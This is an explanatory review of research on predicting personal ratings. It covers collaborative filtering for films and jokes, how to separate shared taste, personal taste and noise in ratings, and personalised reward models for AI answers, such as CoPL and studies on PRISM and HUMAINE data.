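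Matrix factorisation also made the least personalised recommendations of the three, according to GroupLens. This may be why it worked so well for new users, since a method that stays close to the average when it has little information avoids the worst errors. It is more surprising that similarity between films did poorly, because the equivalent method for jokes did best once people had rated about 90. The numbers in the table should not be treated as universal thresholds, because the Jester simulation used small communities in which everyone had rated everything, while most MovieLens users have rated only a small share of the films.

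When to switch from the crowd to similar people also depends on the person's taste. If Ana's opinion were only 0.2 stars from the average, the crowd's error would be about 0.04, which is lower than the 0.1 from ten perfect matches. If it were a full star away, the crowd's error would be about 1. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) found that methods relying heavily on similarity could not beat the average for Jester users with mainstream taste who were about equally similar to everyone, even after they had rated many jokes. Users with unusual taste who closely resembled some users and not others had the most to gain from these methods.

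In practice, people with unusual taste often get the worst predictions. Analytis and Hager (2023), in *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, ran five algorithms on film ratings from MovieLens, joke ratings from Jester and ratings of photographs of faces. They measured how often each algorithm correctly predicted which of two items a person had rated higher. For the method based on similar users, the results were:

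| Dataset | Average over all users | Worst 1% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 65% | 43% |
| Faces | 71% | 46% |
| Jokes | 66% | 45% |

For the worst 1% of users, the predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Some of these users probably had bad luck, particularly on MovieLens, where a user may have only 20 ratings and the test used a fifth of them at a time. But luck can't explain the whole pattern. Analytis and Hager calculated each user's average correlation with all other users, and how widely those correlations varied. Together, these two measures explained 54% of the differences in accuracy between users for films, 69% for jokes and 79% for faces. The users with consistently poor predictions had correlations that were below zero on average and varied little.

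Such users disagree with the majority but have few close matches. A prediction that leans towards the average will tend to put items in the wrong order for them. Reversing other people's ratings, which worked for Cal, requires strong negative correlations, and a person who disagrees slightly with everyone doesn't have any. Close matches are scarce in general. *Exploring an opinion network for taste prediction* reports that the few users most similar to a person predicted that person's film votes best, while the much larger number of moderately similar users predicted them poorly.

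### Better descriptions of the item

Cast and genre are a small part of what someone can learn about a film before watching it. Chen and colleagues' main experiment gives some idea of how much more there is. MovieLens had asked the members to guess how they would rate each film, and the researchers compared these guesses with the ratings that followed:

| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Correlation with what the averages leave unexplained |
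|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Regression combining all methods | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Similar-films method | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.39 |

In a related experiment with a similar survey, members saw only the title and poster when they answered, although they might have known the director's other work or heard about the film from a friend. Their guesses evidently contained information about how well the film suited them that other people's ratings and the genre labels both lacked. A program with a fuller description of the film might recover some of this information, but it would still lack what members privately know about their own taste.

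This evidence is limited. Only 551 of the members' 26,020 guesses led to a usable later rating, mostly for films that the members had presumably chosen to watch. For another 238 guesses, the member had already rated the film but then reported not having seen it. These were mostly old films with many ratings, and the algorithms did at least as well as the members on them.

Other research has found that people predict their own enjoyment badly. In a 2009 speed-dating experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, another person's report of dating the same individual was a better guide to how much people would enjoy a date than their own prediction from a profile, which included a photograph and facts such as age and favourite film. Analytis and colleagues note that their joke results show the opposite, since a joke's length predicted enjoyment better than a random person's opinion did. Which source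 is better depends on how informative the description is and how much people's tastes overlap.

Language models can now judge an item from its full content, and one informal experiment suggests that they can predict its average appeal well. For *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear used two Anthropic models, Haiku and Opus, to score 57 essays from a review contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Each model compared every essay with ten others, scoring it from 0 to 10 each time. The models' combined ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking, and their top five included four of the five finalists in the sample. Philosophybear estimates that the correlation with a perfectly measured reader average would be about 0.80, after adjusting for the limited number of readers per essay.

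A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of human ratings. If two readers' scores typically have a correlation of r, the average of n readers' scores has this correlation with the average over a very large number of readers:

√(nr / (1 + (n − 1)r))

A correlation of 0.80 is as informative as ratings from about seven readers if r = 0.2, or about two if r = 0.5. The contest results don't show which value of r is right, but for essays on which readers often disagree, the models' scores could be nearly as informative as the ten ratings in Pilászy and Tikk's test. If so, ratings would lose much of the advantage they had over metadata for new items.

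The experiment was small, and the contest results were public, so the models could have memorised them, though philosophybear thinks this unlikely. It also tested only how well the models predicted average preferences. A single ranking cannot be right for two readers with opposite tastes, so the experiment does not show whether the models can predict what a particular reader will like.

Gilley (2025), in *Aesthetics are Semantically Linear*, used content to predict individual ratings of Flickr photographs that 210 paid raters had scored from 1 to 5. For each rater he tested, he showed a model that can process images up to four photographs the rater liked and up to four they disliked, and asked it to name an attribute that separated them. A second model scored every photograph on that attribute from 0 to 1. Gilley then fitted a weighted sum of the attributes to the rater's scores, kept the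 new attribute if it improved predictions on a separate set of photographs, and repeated these steps. With 5 to 10 attributes, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the raters' scores on photographs held back for testing. The best earlier method he lists, from 2024, reached 0.668.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from one blog post, and Gilley doesn't report how many raters he tested. It is also unclear how much of the 0.75 depends on the rater's individual taste. In his example, the attributes with the largest weights are "scenic or aesthetically pleasing subjects", which raises the score, and "amateurish or snapshot quality", which lowers it. Most people would probably agree with both. A model of one rater can be accurate because that rater likes photographs that most people like. Subtracting each photograph's average score would show how much of the accuracy comes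 from individual taste.

Gilley compared his method only with other content-based methods, so his results don't show whether similar raters would have predicted better for photographs that many people have scored. His method could also predict a rater's score for a photograph that nobody has scored, because it needs only the image and that rater's scores for other photographs.

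## How much disagreement between raters of AI answers is stable enough to predict?

Two people may rate the same AI answer differently because they want different things from an answer, because one of them gives high ratings to everything, or because one of them was distracted. Past ratings can't predict when a rater will be distracted, so distraction limits how accurate any method can be, whether it uses content or similar raters.

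A rating of an AI answer can be split into the same four parts as a film rating. The film's appeal corresponds to the answer's shared quality, and the personal match to a lasting personal preference, such as a liking for short answers. Generosity becomes use of the scale, which also includes how widely a rater's scores spread. Noise is whatever would change if the rater judged the same answer again. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this split for labelling tasks in general and adds a term for items that are hard for everyone.

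One rating per person can't separate personal preference from noise, but a repeated rating can, because the preference should persist while the noise changes.

### Rating the same faces twice

This method comes from research on beauty. Psychologists had claimed that people largely share the same standards for attractive faces. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average rating is. Alpha rises with the number of raters, even if individuals agree little. If the scores of 40 raters correlate with each other at 0.25 on average, alpha is (40 × 0.25) / (1 + 39 × 0.25), or 0.93.

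Hönekopp compared shared and private taste directly, which requires people to rate the same faces more than once. The correlation between a rater's first and second scores reflects both kinds of taste, while the correlation between two different raters reflects only shared taste. Subtracting the second correlation from the first leaves the part due to private taste. Differences in how raters use the scale don't affect the result, because a correlation ignores how high or how spread out a person's scores are.

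*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports both correlations for several traits. The last three columns below follow from them, assuming that all raters are equally noisy:

| Trait | Same rater twice | Two raters | Shared | Personal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.79 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37% | 25% | 38% |

When raters judge how dominant faces look, their scores correlate at 0.37 with each other's and at only 0.62 with their own earlier scores. Raters this inconsistent could not be expected to correlate with each other above 0.62, even if they had the same preferences. More of the variation in these ratings is noise than personal preference.

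How much of the stable variation in ratings comes from personal taste depends on what people are rating. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that Hönekopp found about half of the stable variation in attractiveness ratings was shared, and that this proportion depended heavily on how varied the faces were. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women to rate 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Personal taste made up 40% of the stable variation for faces and 75% for the art. The same should hold for AI answers. If a dataset mixes excellent answers with terrible ones, most of the stable variation will be shared, while closely matched answers leave more room for personal preference.

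### The noise ceiling

When raters compare two answers, the same subtraction works with agreement rates. Let s be how often raters repeat their own earlier choice, and b how often two raters make the same choice. If the order of the answers is random, the parts are:

- shared: 2b − 1
- personal: 2(s − b)
- noise: 2(1 − s)

If raters repeat their own choices 80% of the time and agree with each other 70% of the time, the variation in their choices is 40% shared preference, 20% personal preference and 40% noise. A rater's generosity doesn't contribute, because it raises the scores of both answers in a comparison equally.

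Self-agreement also limits how accurate a predictor can be. Suppose that on each occasion a rater gives their true preference with probability p, independently of what they chose before. Two occasions then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a rater makes the same comparison twice and gives their true preference with probability p = 0.8 each time. They give the true preference both times in 64% of cases and the opposite both times in 4%, so their two judgments agree 68% of the time. Conversely, an agreement rate of s implies p = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2. When p is 0.8, a predictor that knew every rater's true preference would still be wrong about one judgment in five, and this limit on accuracy is called the noise ceiling.

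The calculation assumes that p is the same for every comparison. If it varies, the ceiling is lower. For example, if raters are certain about 36% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 64%, they will still repeat 36% + 32% = 68% of their choices, but no predictor can score above 68%. An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%.

The ceiling applies to predictions of single judgments. If a developer collects three judgments from the same rater on each comparison and tests against the majority, the ceiling for a rater with p = 0.8 rises to about 90%, because the majority matches the rater's true preference that often.

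A pooled reward model has a separate accuracy ceiling because it ignores who is judging. The same formula gives this ceiling if agreement between raters replaces self-agreement. For the InstructGPT raters, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. To estimate how much a model could gain by knowing the rater, a developer would also need to know how often those raters agreed with themselves.

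### Asking raters again

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that studies rarely report whether raters give the same answer when asked again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer in each pair using stored facts about the participant, and the other without them. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices:

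| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 85% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 71% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 80% |

A slight preference was only a little more repeatable than a coin toss, so the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences. Its accuracy of 72.8% should therefore be compared with the ceiling in the top row.

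These figures are rough. With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 79%, so the highest possible ceiling could be anywhere from 69% to 88%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the comparisons came from only ten people. A participant who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, although they might have picked the same answer again if forced to choose. But some participants may have remembered their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

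The study also can't show how much of the stable part is personal. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two participants judged the same pair, and agreement between raters can't be measured and subtracted from the stable part.

People can be much more consistent about AI answers when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rescored some pairs after a delay, with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for form in 18 and for meaning in 19. The average changes were so small that every changed score must have moved by one point. Rating similarity is different from choosing a preferred answer, but the result suggests that repeated judgments of AI answers aren't always as inconsistent as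 those in the memory study.

### Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings reflect no preference at all. They looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater saw the prompt "Hello" and the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got scores of 87 and 54 from a single person.

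The researchers classified 44 such cases. In 25, including the greeting, they judged that the rater had no real preference to report. In 14, including the Kanye answer, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind. For example, a neutral answer can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers had selected cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 near-identical pairs they found, 136 (20%) differed by that much.

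Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs, a much higher figure. The conflicts probably aren't noise, because the pairs were matched by how similar the prompts were, and PRISM raters score several answers to one prompt. Many pairs may therefore contain two different answers, which a consistent rater would score differently. In the appendix, the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which fits this explanation.

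### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts in the PluriHarms dataset. In that dataset, 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in this dataset, so the researchers had to find inconsistent raters in another way. They used three language models to sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept a label only if all three models agreed on it. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated:

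inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many prompts drawn at random from the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the spread of the scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

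But a careful rater can also have a ratio near 1, because the ratio measures whether people judge by theme, not whether they are consistent. Suppose a rater gives 90 to every dangerous request and 10 to every mild one, whatever the theme. If each theme contains both kinds, the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset, even if the rater would give the same scores again.

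The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. To see how this affected majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the low-ratio half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (about 11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the high-ratio half flipped it for 11 (about 7%). The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both.

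These flips show that the two groups judge harm differently, but not that the remaining raters' labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Hard items or careless raters?

Inconsistency may come from the items rather than careless raters. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) assumes that raters usually do their best, and that their labels vary because an item is ambiguous, the rater is unsure, people really disagree, or several labels are correct.

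Some of the evidence from Ghafouri and colleagues supports this view. The inconsistency ratios form a continuous spread, with no separate group of bad raters, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predict them well. In their regression, differences between themes account for about half of the variance left unexplained by the predictors, and differences between raters account for about a tenth. However, a theme could also have high ratios because its prompts range from mild to severe.

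Chew and colleagues had a better test, using a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher for ambiguous items. Some of that difference arises because the researchers used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items.

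The results changed when a label counted as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it. The choice of item then had almost no effect on the error rate. Some raters rejected their own labels far more often than others, and labels on ambiguous items were slightly less likely to be rejected. Ambiguous items therefore made raters disagree with each other without making them more likely to reject their own labels, and a program could learn that kind of disagreement. However, there were only four raters, and a person can accept an old label as reasonable even if they wouldn't choose it again.

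Dropping inconsistent raters removes noise if they were careless, but it throws away good judgments if they happened to get hard items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that each rater has at least 15 to 20 repeats. That is too few to rank individual raters, because a rater who makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats has a 95% interval for consistency of about 62% to 98%. But it is plenty for estimating the noise ceiling of a whole dataset. With 100 such raters and 2,000 repeats, the interval is about 78% to 82%, or slightly wider if raters differ in consistency.

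### Correcting for generous and harsh raters

Use of the scale is easier to measure, because it shows up in ordinary ratings without any repeats. *PEBS* describes a way to correct for it after a developer has trained a pooled reward model. For each rater, a program fits a straight line from the model's scores to the person's ratings:

predicted rating = offset + slope × reward model's score

The offset is higher for generous raters, and the slope is steeper for people who spread their ratings widely. With only a few ratings, a line fitted to one person mostly follows noise. The program therefore moves each person's offset and slope towards the population mean, a technique named shrinkage or partial pooling. The weight on the person's own estimate is:

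weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

On PRISM's 100-point scale, the offsets have a variance of about 116 between raters, and single ratings have a noise variance of about 552. Suppose Ana's ratings average 20 points above the population line. If she has given six ratings, the sampling variance of her average is 552 / 6 = 92 and the weight is 116 / (116 + 92) = 0.56, so the program raises its predictions for her by about 11 points. With 20 ratings it would raise them by 16 points, and with 100 by 19.

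Across 1,394 PRISM raters, fitting a separate line for each rater with shrinkage reduced the typical error by 8.58%, from 25.52 points with one line for everybody to 23.33. Separate lines without shrinkage gave an error of 23.73. Nearly all of the gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% on their own, compared with 0.74% for the slopes alone. The offsets helped even when the reward model's scores were shuffled, because their benefit depends only on how high a person's ratings tend to be.

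The gain was smaller in stricter tests: 7.55% when the program learned from a person's earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and 5.88% when it predicted ratings for a whole conversation it had not seen. The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the single line, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Moving estimates towards the mean does the most harm to predictions for people who really are unusual but have rated little.

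The correction reduced the error on PluriHarms as well, by 9.66%, which suggests that some of the 13-point gap between the two groups of raters there may come from how they use the scale. With a fixed cutoff of 50, scoring generously or harshly can change a label even if everyone ranks the prompts in the same order.

The correction reverses which answer the model expects a rater to prefer only if that rater's slope is negative, which happened for one rater in 1,394. Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1 and 2. A rater with an offset of 60 and a slope of 5 should rate them 65 and 70, and one with an offset of 20 and a slope of 15 should rate them 35 and 50, so both should prefer the second answer. On PRISM, the model picked the preferred answer 68.34% of the time both before and after the correction.

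## For AI answers, do similar raters predict better than content?

In simulations, similar raters' judgments predict how a rater will judge AI answers much better than the text does, but the simulations make similarity unusually easy to use. With human raters, knowing who is judging has improved predictions only slightly. No published study seems to test content, rater similarity and both together on the same human comparisons, so the available evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the question.

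### A graph of raters and answers

CoPL, Choi and colleagues' method, contains both kinds of predictor. One is a graph that links raters to answers without using the text. The other is a reward model that uses both the text and a rater vector from the graph.

Every rater and every answer is a point in the graph. A positive link joins a rater to each answer they preferred, and a negative link joins them to each answer they rejected. Suppose Ana judged pairs 1 and 2, Ben judged pairs 2 and 3, and Eve judged pairs 3 and 4. The answers in pair 2 then connect Ana to Ben, and the answers in pair 3 connect Ben to Eve.

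A procedure named message passing spreads information along these paths. Each rater and each answer starts with a vector of 512 random numbers. In every round, the program recalculates a rater's vector from the answers they have judged:

new rater vector = ψ( W₀·rater + Σ over preferred answers α(W₁·answer + W₂·(answer ⊙ rater)) + Σ over rejected answers β(W₃·answer + W₄·(answer ⊙ rater)) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, the Ws are matrices that the program fits during training, and ψ is a simple nonlinear function. The weights α and β are smaller for answers that many raters preferred or rejected, much as Breese and colleagues gave less weight to films that many people had rated. The program recalculates each answer's vector from its raters in the same way. Information from Eve takes four rounds to reach Ana (Eve to pair 3, to Ben, to pair 2, to Ana), which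 is the number of rounds Choi and colleagues used.

A rater's predicted score for an answer is the product of the rater's final vector and the answer's, as in matrix factorisation. Training adjusts the matrices and the starting vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In one test, removing the negative links, which represent rejected answers, cut the graph's accuracy from 84.8% to 72.9%.

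The graph cannot score new answers, so Choi and colleagues trained a reward model that can, based on Google's Gemma family of language models. It has eight small sets of extra weights, and the rater's vector determines which one the model uses. All raters share a ninth set. Raters with similar vectors will usually get the same one of the eight, and therefore similar scores for any text.

CoPL builds a new rater's vector from a few judgments. It finds existing raters who preferred at least one of the same answers and averages their vectors, giving more weight to vectors that make the new rater's choices more probable. Suppose the new rater has made two choices. The first existing rater's vector gives those choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the second's gives 0.7 and 0.7, and the third's gives 0.1 and 0.7. Multiplying each pair gives 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07. Weights proportional to these products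 would be 50%, 44% and 6%, but Choi and colleagues used a setting that exaggerates the differences, so the weights would be about 87%, 13% and almost zero.

The procedure resembles Pennock and colleagues' method for films and is slightly more accurate than the obvious alternatives. With four groups of synthetic raters and 16 judgments from each new rater, its accuracy on new pairs was 61.6%, compared with 59.9% for an unweighted average of the same candidates and 59.2% for fitting a new vector directly to the 16 judgments.

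### Why 90% against 63% is not a fair comparison

In their March 2025 preprint, Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 synthetic raters and 25,993 pairs of answers. The answers came from a dataset that scores each one for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each synthetic rater always chose the answer with the higher score on one of these qualities. In one version, half of the raters went by helpfulness and half by honesty, and each judged 8 pairs. In the other, each quality had 2,500 raters, who judged 16 pairs each. These are the results with the smallest version of Gemma, which has about 2 billion parameters:

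| Predictor | Tested on | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, without text | Answers that raters had already judged | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Text model with rater vectors | New pairs | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Separate text model for each true group | New pairs | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| Pooled text model | New pairs | 61.8% | 56.2% |

When the number of judgments varied from rater to rater, the graph scored 84.3% and 87.7%. The version published at the EMNLP conference later in 2025 reports the same figures.

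The graph appears to beat the text models by more than 20 percentage points, but the two had different tests. Choi and colleagues tested the graph by hiding some of a rater's judgments on answers that other raters had judged. The text models had to predict judgments on pairs that nobody had judged during training. A fair comparison would test both on the same pairs, and Choi and colleagues report no such test.

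The synthetic raters also make the graph's task easier because the raters in each group are copies of one another. Two raters chosen at random have, on average, only 0.0025 pairs in common in the first version and 0.01 in the second. But once the graph has identified a rater's group, a single judgment of a pair by any other member gives that rater's answer for the pair.

In both versions, each pair has an average of about 1.5 judgments from any one group, so about 79% of pairs have at least one. By a rough calculation, a program that knew the groups could copy the right answer for those pairs, guess on the rest, and be right about 89% of the time overall. The graph has to infer the groups, and its accuracy of 85% to 90% is close to that.

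Human raters with similar tastes still disagree. If two members of a group agreed on only 75% of pairs, the look-up method would predict correctly about 70% of the time. Collecting more judgments per pair would improve its accuracy but would also cost more.

A text model did little better when it had the true groups, so the low scores of the text models need a separate explanation. Choi and colleagues trained a separate model for each group on that group's choices for every training pair. These models did not have to infer which group a rater belonged to, yet they scored only 62% to 65% on new pairs, or 62% to 67% with a larger Gemma of about 7 billion parameters. Their errors therefore come from failing to judge a quality such as honesty from the text. Choi and colleagues suggest that their language models were too small to detect subtle differences between answers. However, when they ran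 CoPL on the four groups, its accuracy rose only from 62.6% with the smallest model to 63.2% with a 27-billion-parameter model.

### What similar raters add to a text model

CoPL contains one fair comparison, which tests text models on the same new pairs but gives them different information about the rater. On the four groups, the pooled model was 56.2% accurate. Adding a vector for each rater, fitted without the graph, raised accuracy only to 56.8%, while vectors from the graph raised it to 62.6%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from linking raters to one another.

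On the two groups, the gain over the pooled model was only 2 points, because two opposite changes partly cancelled out:

| Type of pair | Pooled text model | Text model with rater vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups prefer the same answer | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| The groups prefer different answers | 49.9% | 56.9% |

The pooled model did no better than chance on pairs that divided the groups, because it gave both groups the same prediction. Adding the rater vectors improved predictions on these pairs but made them slightly worse on the pairs where everyone agreed, about half of the total.

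Choi and colleagues also used the graph to fill in every rater's missing judgments, then trained the text model on the completed table. This should help if the text model mainly lacks data. The resulting model scored 62.8% on the two groups and 62.3% on the four, slightly worse than when trained on the real judgments alone, so the graph's high accuracy on old answers did not carry over to new ones.

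The EMNLP version adds two datasets. The first is TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts and pairs of summaries. Choi and colleagues replaced the human judgments with those of two synthetic groups, one preferring the shorter summary and the other the longer. The pooled model scored 49.6% and CoPL scored 96.6%, which shows how much rater information can help when tastes are exactly opposed and depend on something obvious in the text. The models given the true groups scored only 73.1%, even though they just had to learn whether each group likes short or long summaries, so their scores can't be a reliable upper limit on what a text model could do.

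The second new dataset, PersonalLLM, has no fixed groups. Each synthetic rater's preferences are a different mixture of four reward models, so no two raters are exact copies. CoPL scored 74.9%, compared with 62.9% for the pooled model and 70.8% for the best of the other personalised reward models that Choi and colleagues tested. But with the settings they used, about half of the raters would get more than 90% of their preferences from one of the four reward models, which makes it easy to find a close match.

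CoPL also needs enough data and reasonably balanced groups. Its accuracy fell with 5,000 raters instead of 10,000, but recovered when each rater gave twice as many judgments. Accuracy for the group that judged by truthfulness was 57.2% when the four groups were equal in size, and 52.6% when the sizes were in the ratio 4:3:2:1 and this group was the smallest. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on raters having judged some of the same answers, and suggest that future versions could link answers with similar text instead.

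### Five people judging Reddit summaries

The benefit largely disappears when the Reddit judgments come from people. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of predicting preferences, using the original judgments of the five people who had contributed most to TL;DR. The methods included a pooled reward model, a separate reward model for each person, and a personalised model trained on everyone's judgments, with a vector for each rater. Seven of the eight did about equally well on the Reddit summaries. The other method looked up a rater's three most relevant earlier judgments and asked a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict the next one, which worked little better than guessing.

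Dong and colleagues attribute the result to how similar the five raters were, since each agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs. They also note that people rarely repeat their own judgments perfectly, and suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9. If so, a model that predicted the majority would already be close to the noise ceiling. The true ceiling is unknown because the study has no repeated judgments from these raters.

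The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Dong and colleagues report that at least one rater dissented on 49% of pairs, and at least 30% of raters dissented on 27%. If all five raters judged every pair, then 51% of pairs were unanimous, 22% had one dissenter and 27% had two. Under that assumption, a rater would match the majority of all five 85% of the time, which fits the reported range, but would match the majority of the *other four* only about 77% of the time, with ties broken at random. Individual taste may therefore affect these judgments more than the figures of 81% to 87% suggest, although some of the disagreement could be noise.

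Dong and colleagues found much larger gains on two simulated datasets. In one, the raters had opposite preferences on traits such as writing style and level of expertise. In the other, eight reward models supplied the preferences. When raters strongly disagreed, accuracy differed by up to 36% between the best and worst methods. Separate models for each rater were a strong baseline, but a personalised model that learned from all raters improved on them by up to 6%. That improvement is evidence that other raters' judgments help even when a model is given the answers and plenty of judgments from the rater in question.

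One of the eight simulated raters agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this rater badly, a separate model did well, and the personalised model that learned from everybody fell in between. As with films, learning from others is least useful for someone with few close matches.

Dong and colleagues also tested similarity for new simulated raters who had supplied 30, 100 or 300 judgments. For each new rater, they found the existing rater with the most similar preferences and used that rater's reward model unchanged. This method did only marginally better than the pooled model. It is a weak version of collaborative filtering because it relies on a single neighbour, an approach that also did badly for jokes. With so few existing raters to choose from, the closest match may also not have been very similar to the new rater.

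Another method, group preference optimization, worked much better for these new raters. It trains a small model on many raters to learn how preferences tend to vary, so the model can infer a new rater's preferences from a handful of examples without choosing one existing rater as a match. With 30 to 300 of the new rater's judgments, it came close to the accuracy of a model trained on all 100,000.

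Fitting a reward model to one person's preferences can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at both and trained it further on individual raters. They then tested it on RewardBench, which measures whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets but stayed largely stable on the Reddit summaries. The Reddit raters were real people with little individual taste for the model to learn, so training on their ratings changed its judgments less.

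### A limit of 66% for people's own conversations

The Reddit study had five raters and one narrow task. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 23,707 people in the UK and the US, who each talked to two anonymous AI models about a subject of their choice and then said which was better. By June 2026 the project had collected 50,769 judgments with a clear winner.

Prolific's researchers extracted features from each conversation, such as its length, structure, use of flattery, and quality scores from a language model. They used these features to predict which AI model the person had preferred, with about 66% accuracy. Predictions from sentence embeddings, which represent the text as a list of numbers, were about 59% accurate. Prolific attributes the difference to embeddings capturing what a conversation was about better than how well the AI model handled it.

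The researchers then tried several ways to raise accuracy above 66%. They asked a language model to read both conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the rater's reasoning from earlier comparisons. Accuracy changed by about one point. Sorting raters into hidden groups with different preferences gave no improvement. Finally, they had a language model study people's choices and propose features that might explain them, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. These features made predictions 1.4 points worse when a model scored them without seeing the choices, even though the explanations sounded convincing.

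This result hardly tests rater similarity, though it looks like strong evidence that knowing the rater doesn't help. Each person judged their own conversations, so no other rater had judged the same pair. There was also very little history to learn from, since judgments averaged about two per person and only 2,386 people made five or more comparisons. For films, none of the algorithms beat the adjusted average when a new user had given only two ratings.

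The noise ceiling may not be 66% either. Prolific has not yet asked people to repeat their comparisons, and says it can't tell whether the remaining errors reflect noise or preferences that its methods failed to detect. People scored the AI models on four qualities as well as choosing an overall winner, and a single underlying factor explained 65% of the variation in these responses. Prolific considers the match with 66% accuracy unlikely to be a coincidence, and offers it as evidence that 66% is the ceiling. But the two percentages measure different things. If a prediction explained 65% of the variation in a normally distributed preference, it would pick the right winner about 80% of the time.

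Prolific sells researchers access to paid participants, so it benefits from results that make human judgment look hard to replace. It also keeps the conversations private to stop developers from training on them, so outsiders can't check whether a better model would exceed 66%.

### Training on the right person or the wrong one

If knowing the rater matters, a reward model trained on one person should predict that person better than a model trained on someone else. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tested this with ideas for research projects. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated ideas, five for each of 400 requests. For every rater, Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. The table gives the share of pairs of ideas that each reward model put in the right order for the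 two human raters:

| Rater whose judgments trained the model | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Most of what the models learned about one PhD researcher also applied to the other. Each researcher's own model predicted them best, but the other's model came close. For PhD 1, PhD 2's model achieved about 93% of the improvement over chance that PhD 1's own model did. For PhD 2, the corresponding figure for PhD 1's model was about 82%.

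The difference of 1.9 points for PhD 1 could easily be chance. Gu and colleagues give no uncertainty range, but similar comparisons between the language models have a margin of about 3 points either way. The difference of 5.4 points for PhD 2 is less likely to be chance. Both differences may be slightly too large. Training produces several versions of each model, and Gu and colleagues chose the one that did best on the 80 test requests, according to the rater whose judgments had trained it. This gives each person's own model a small advantage in predicting that person's judgments.

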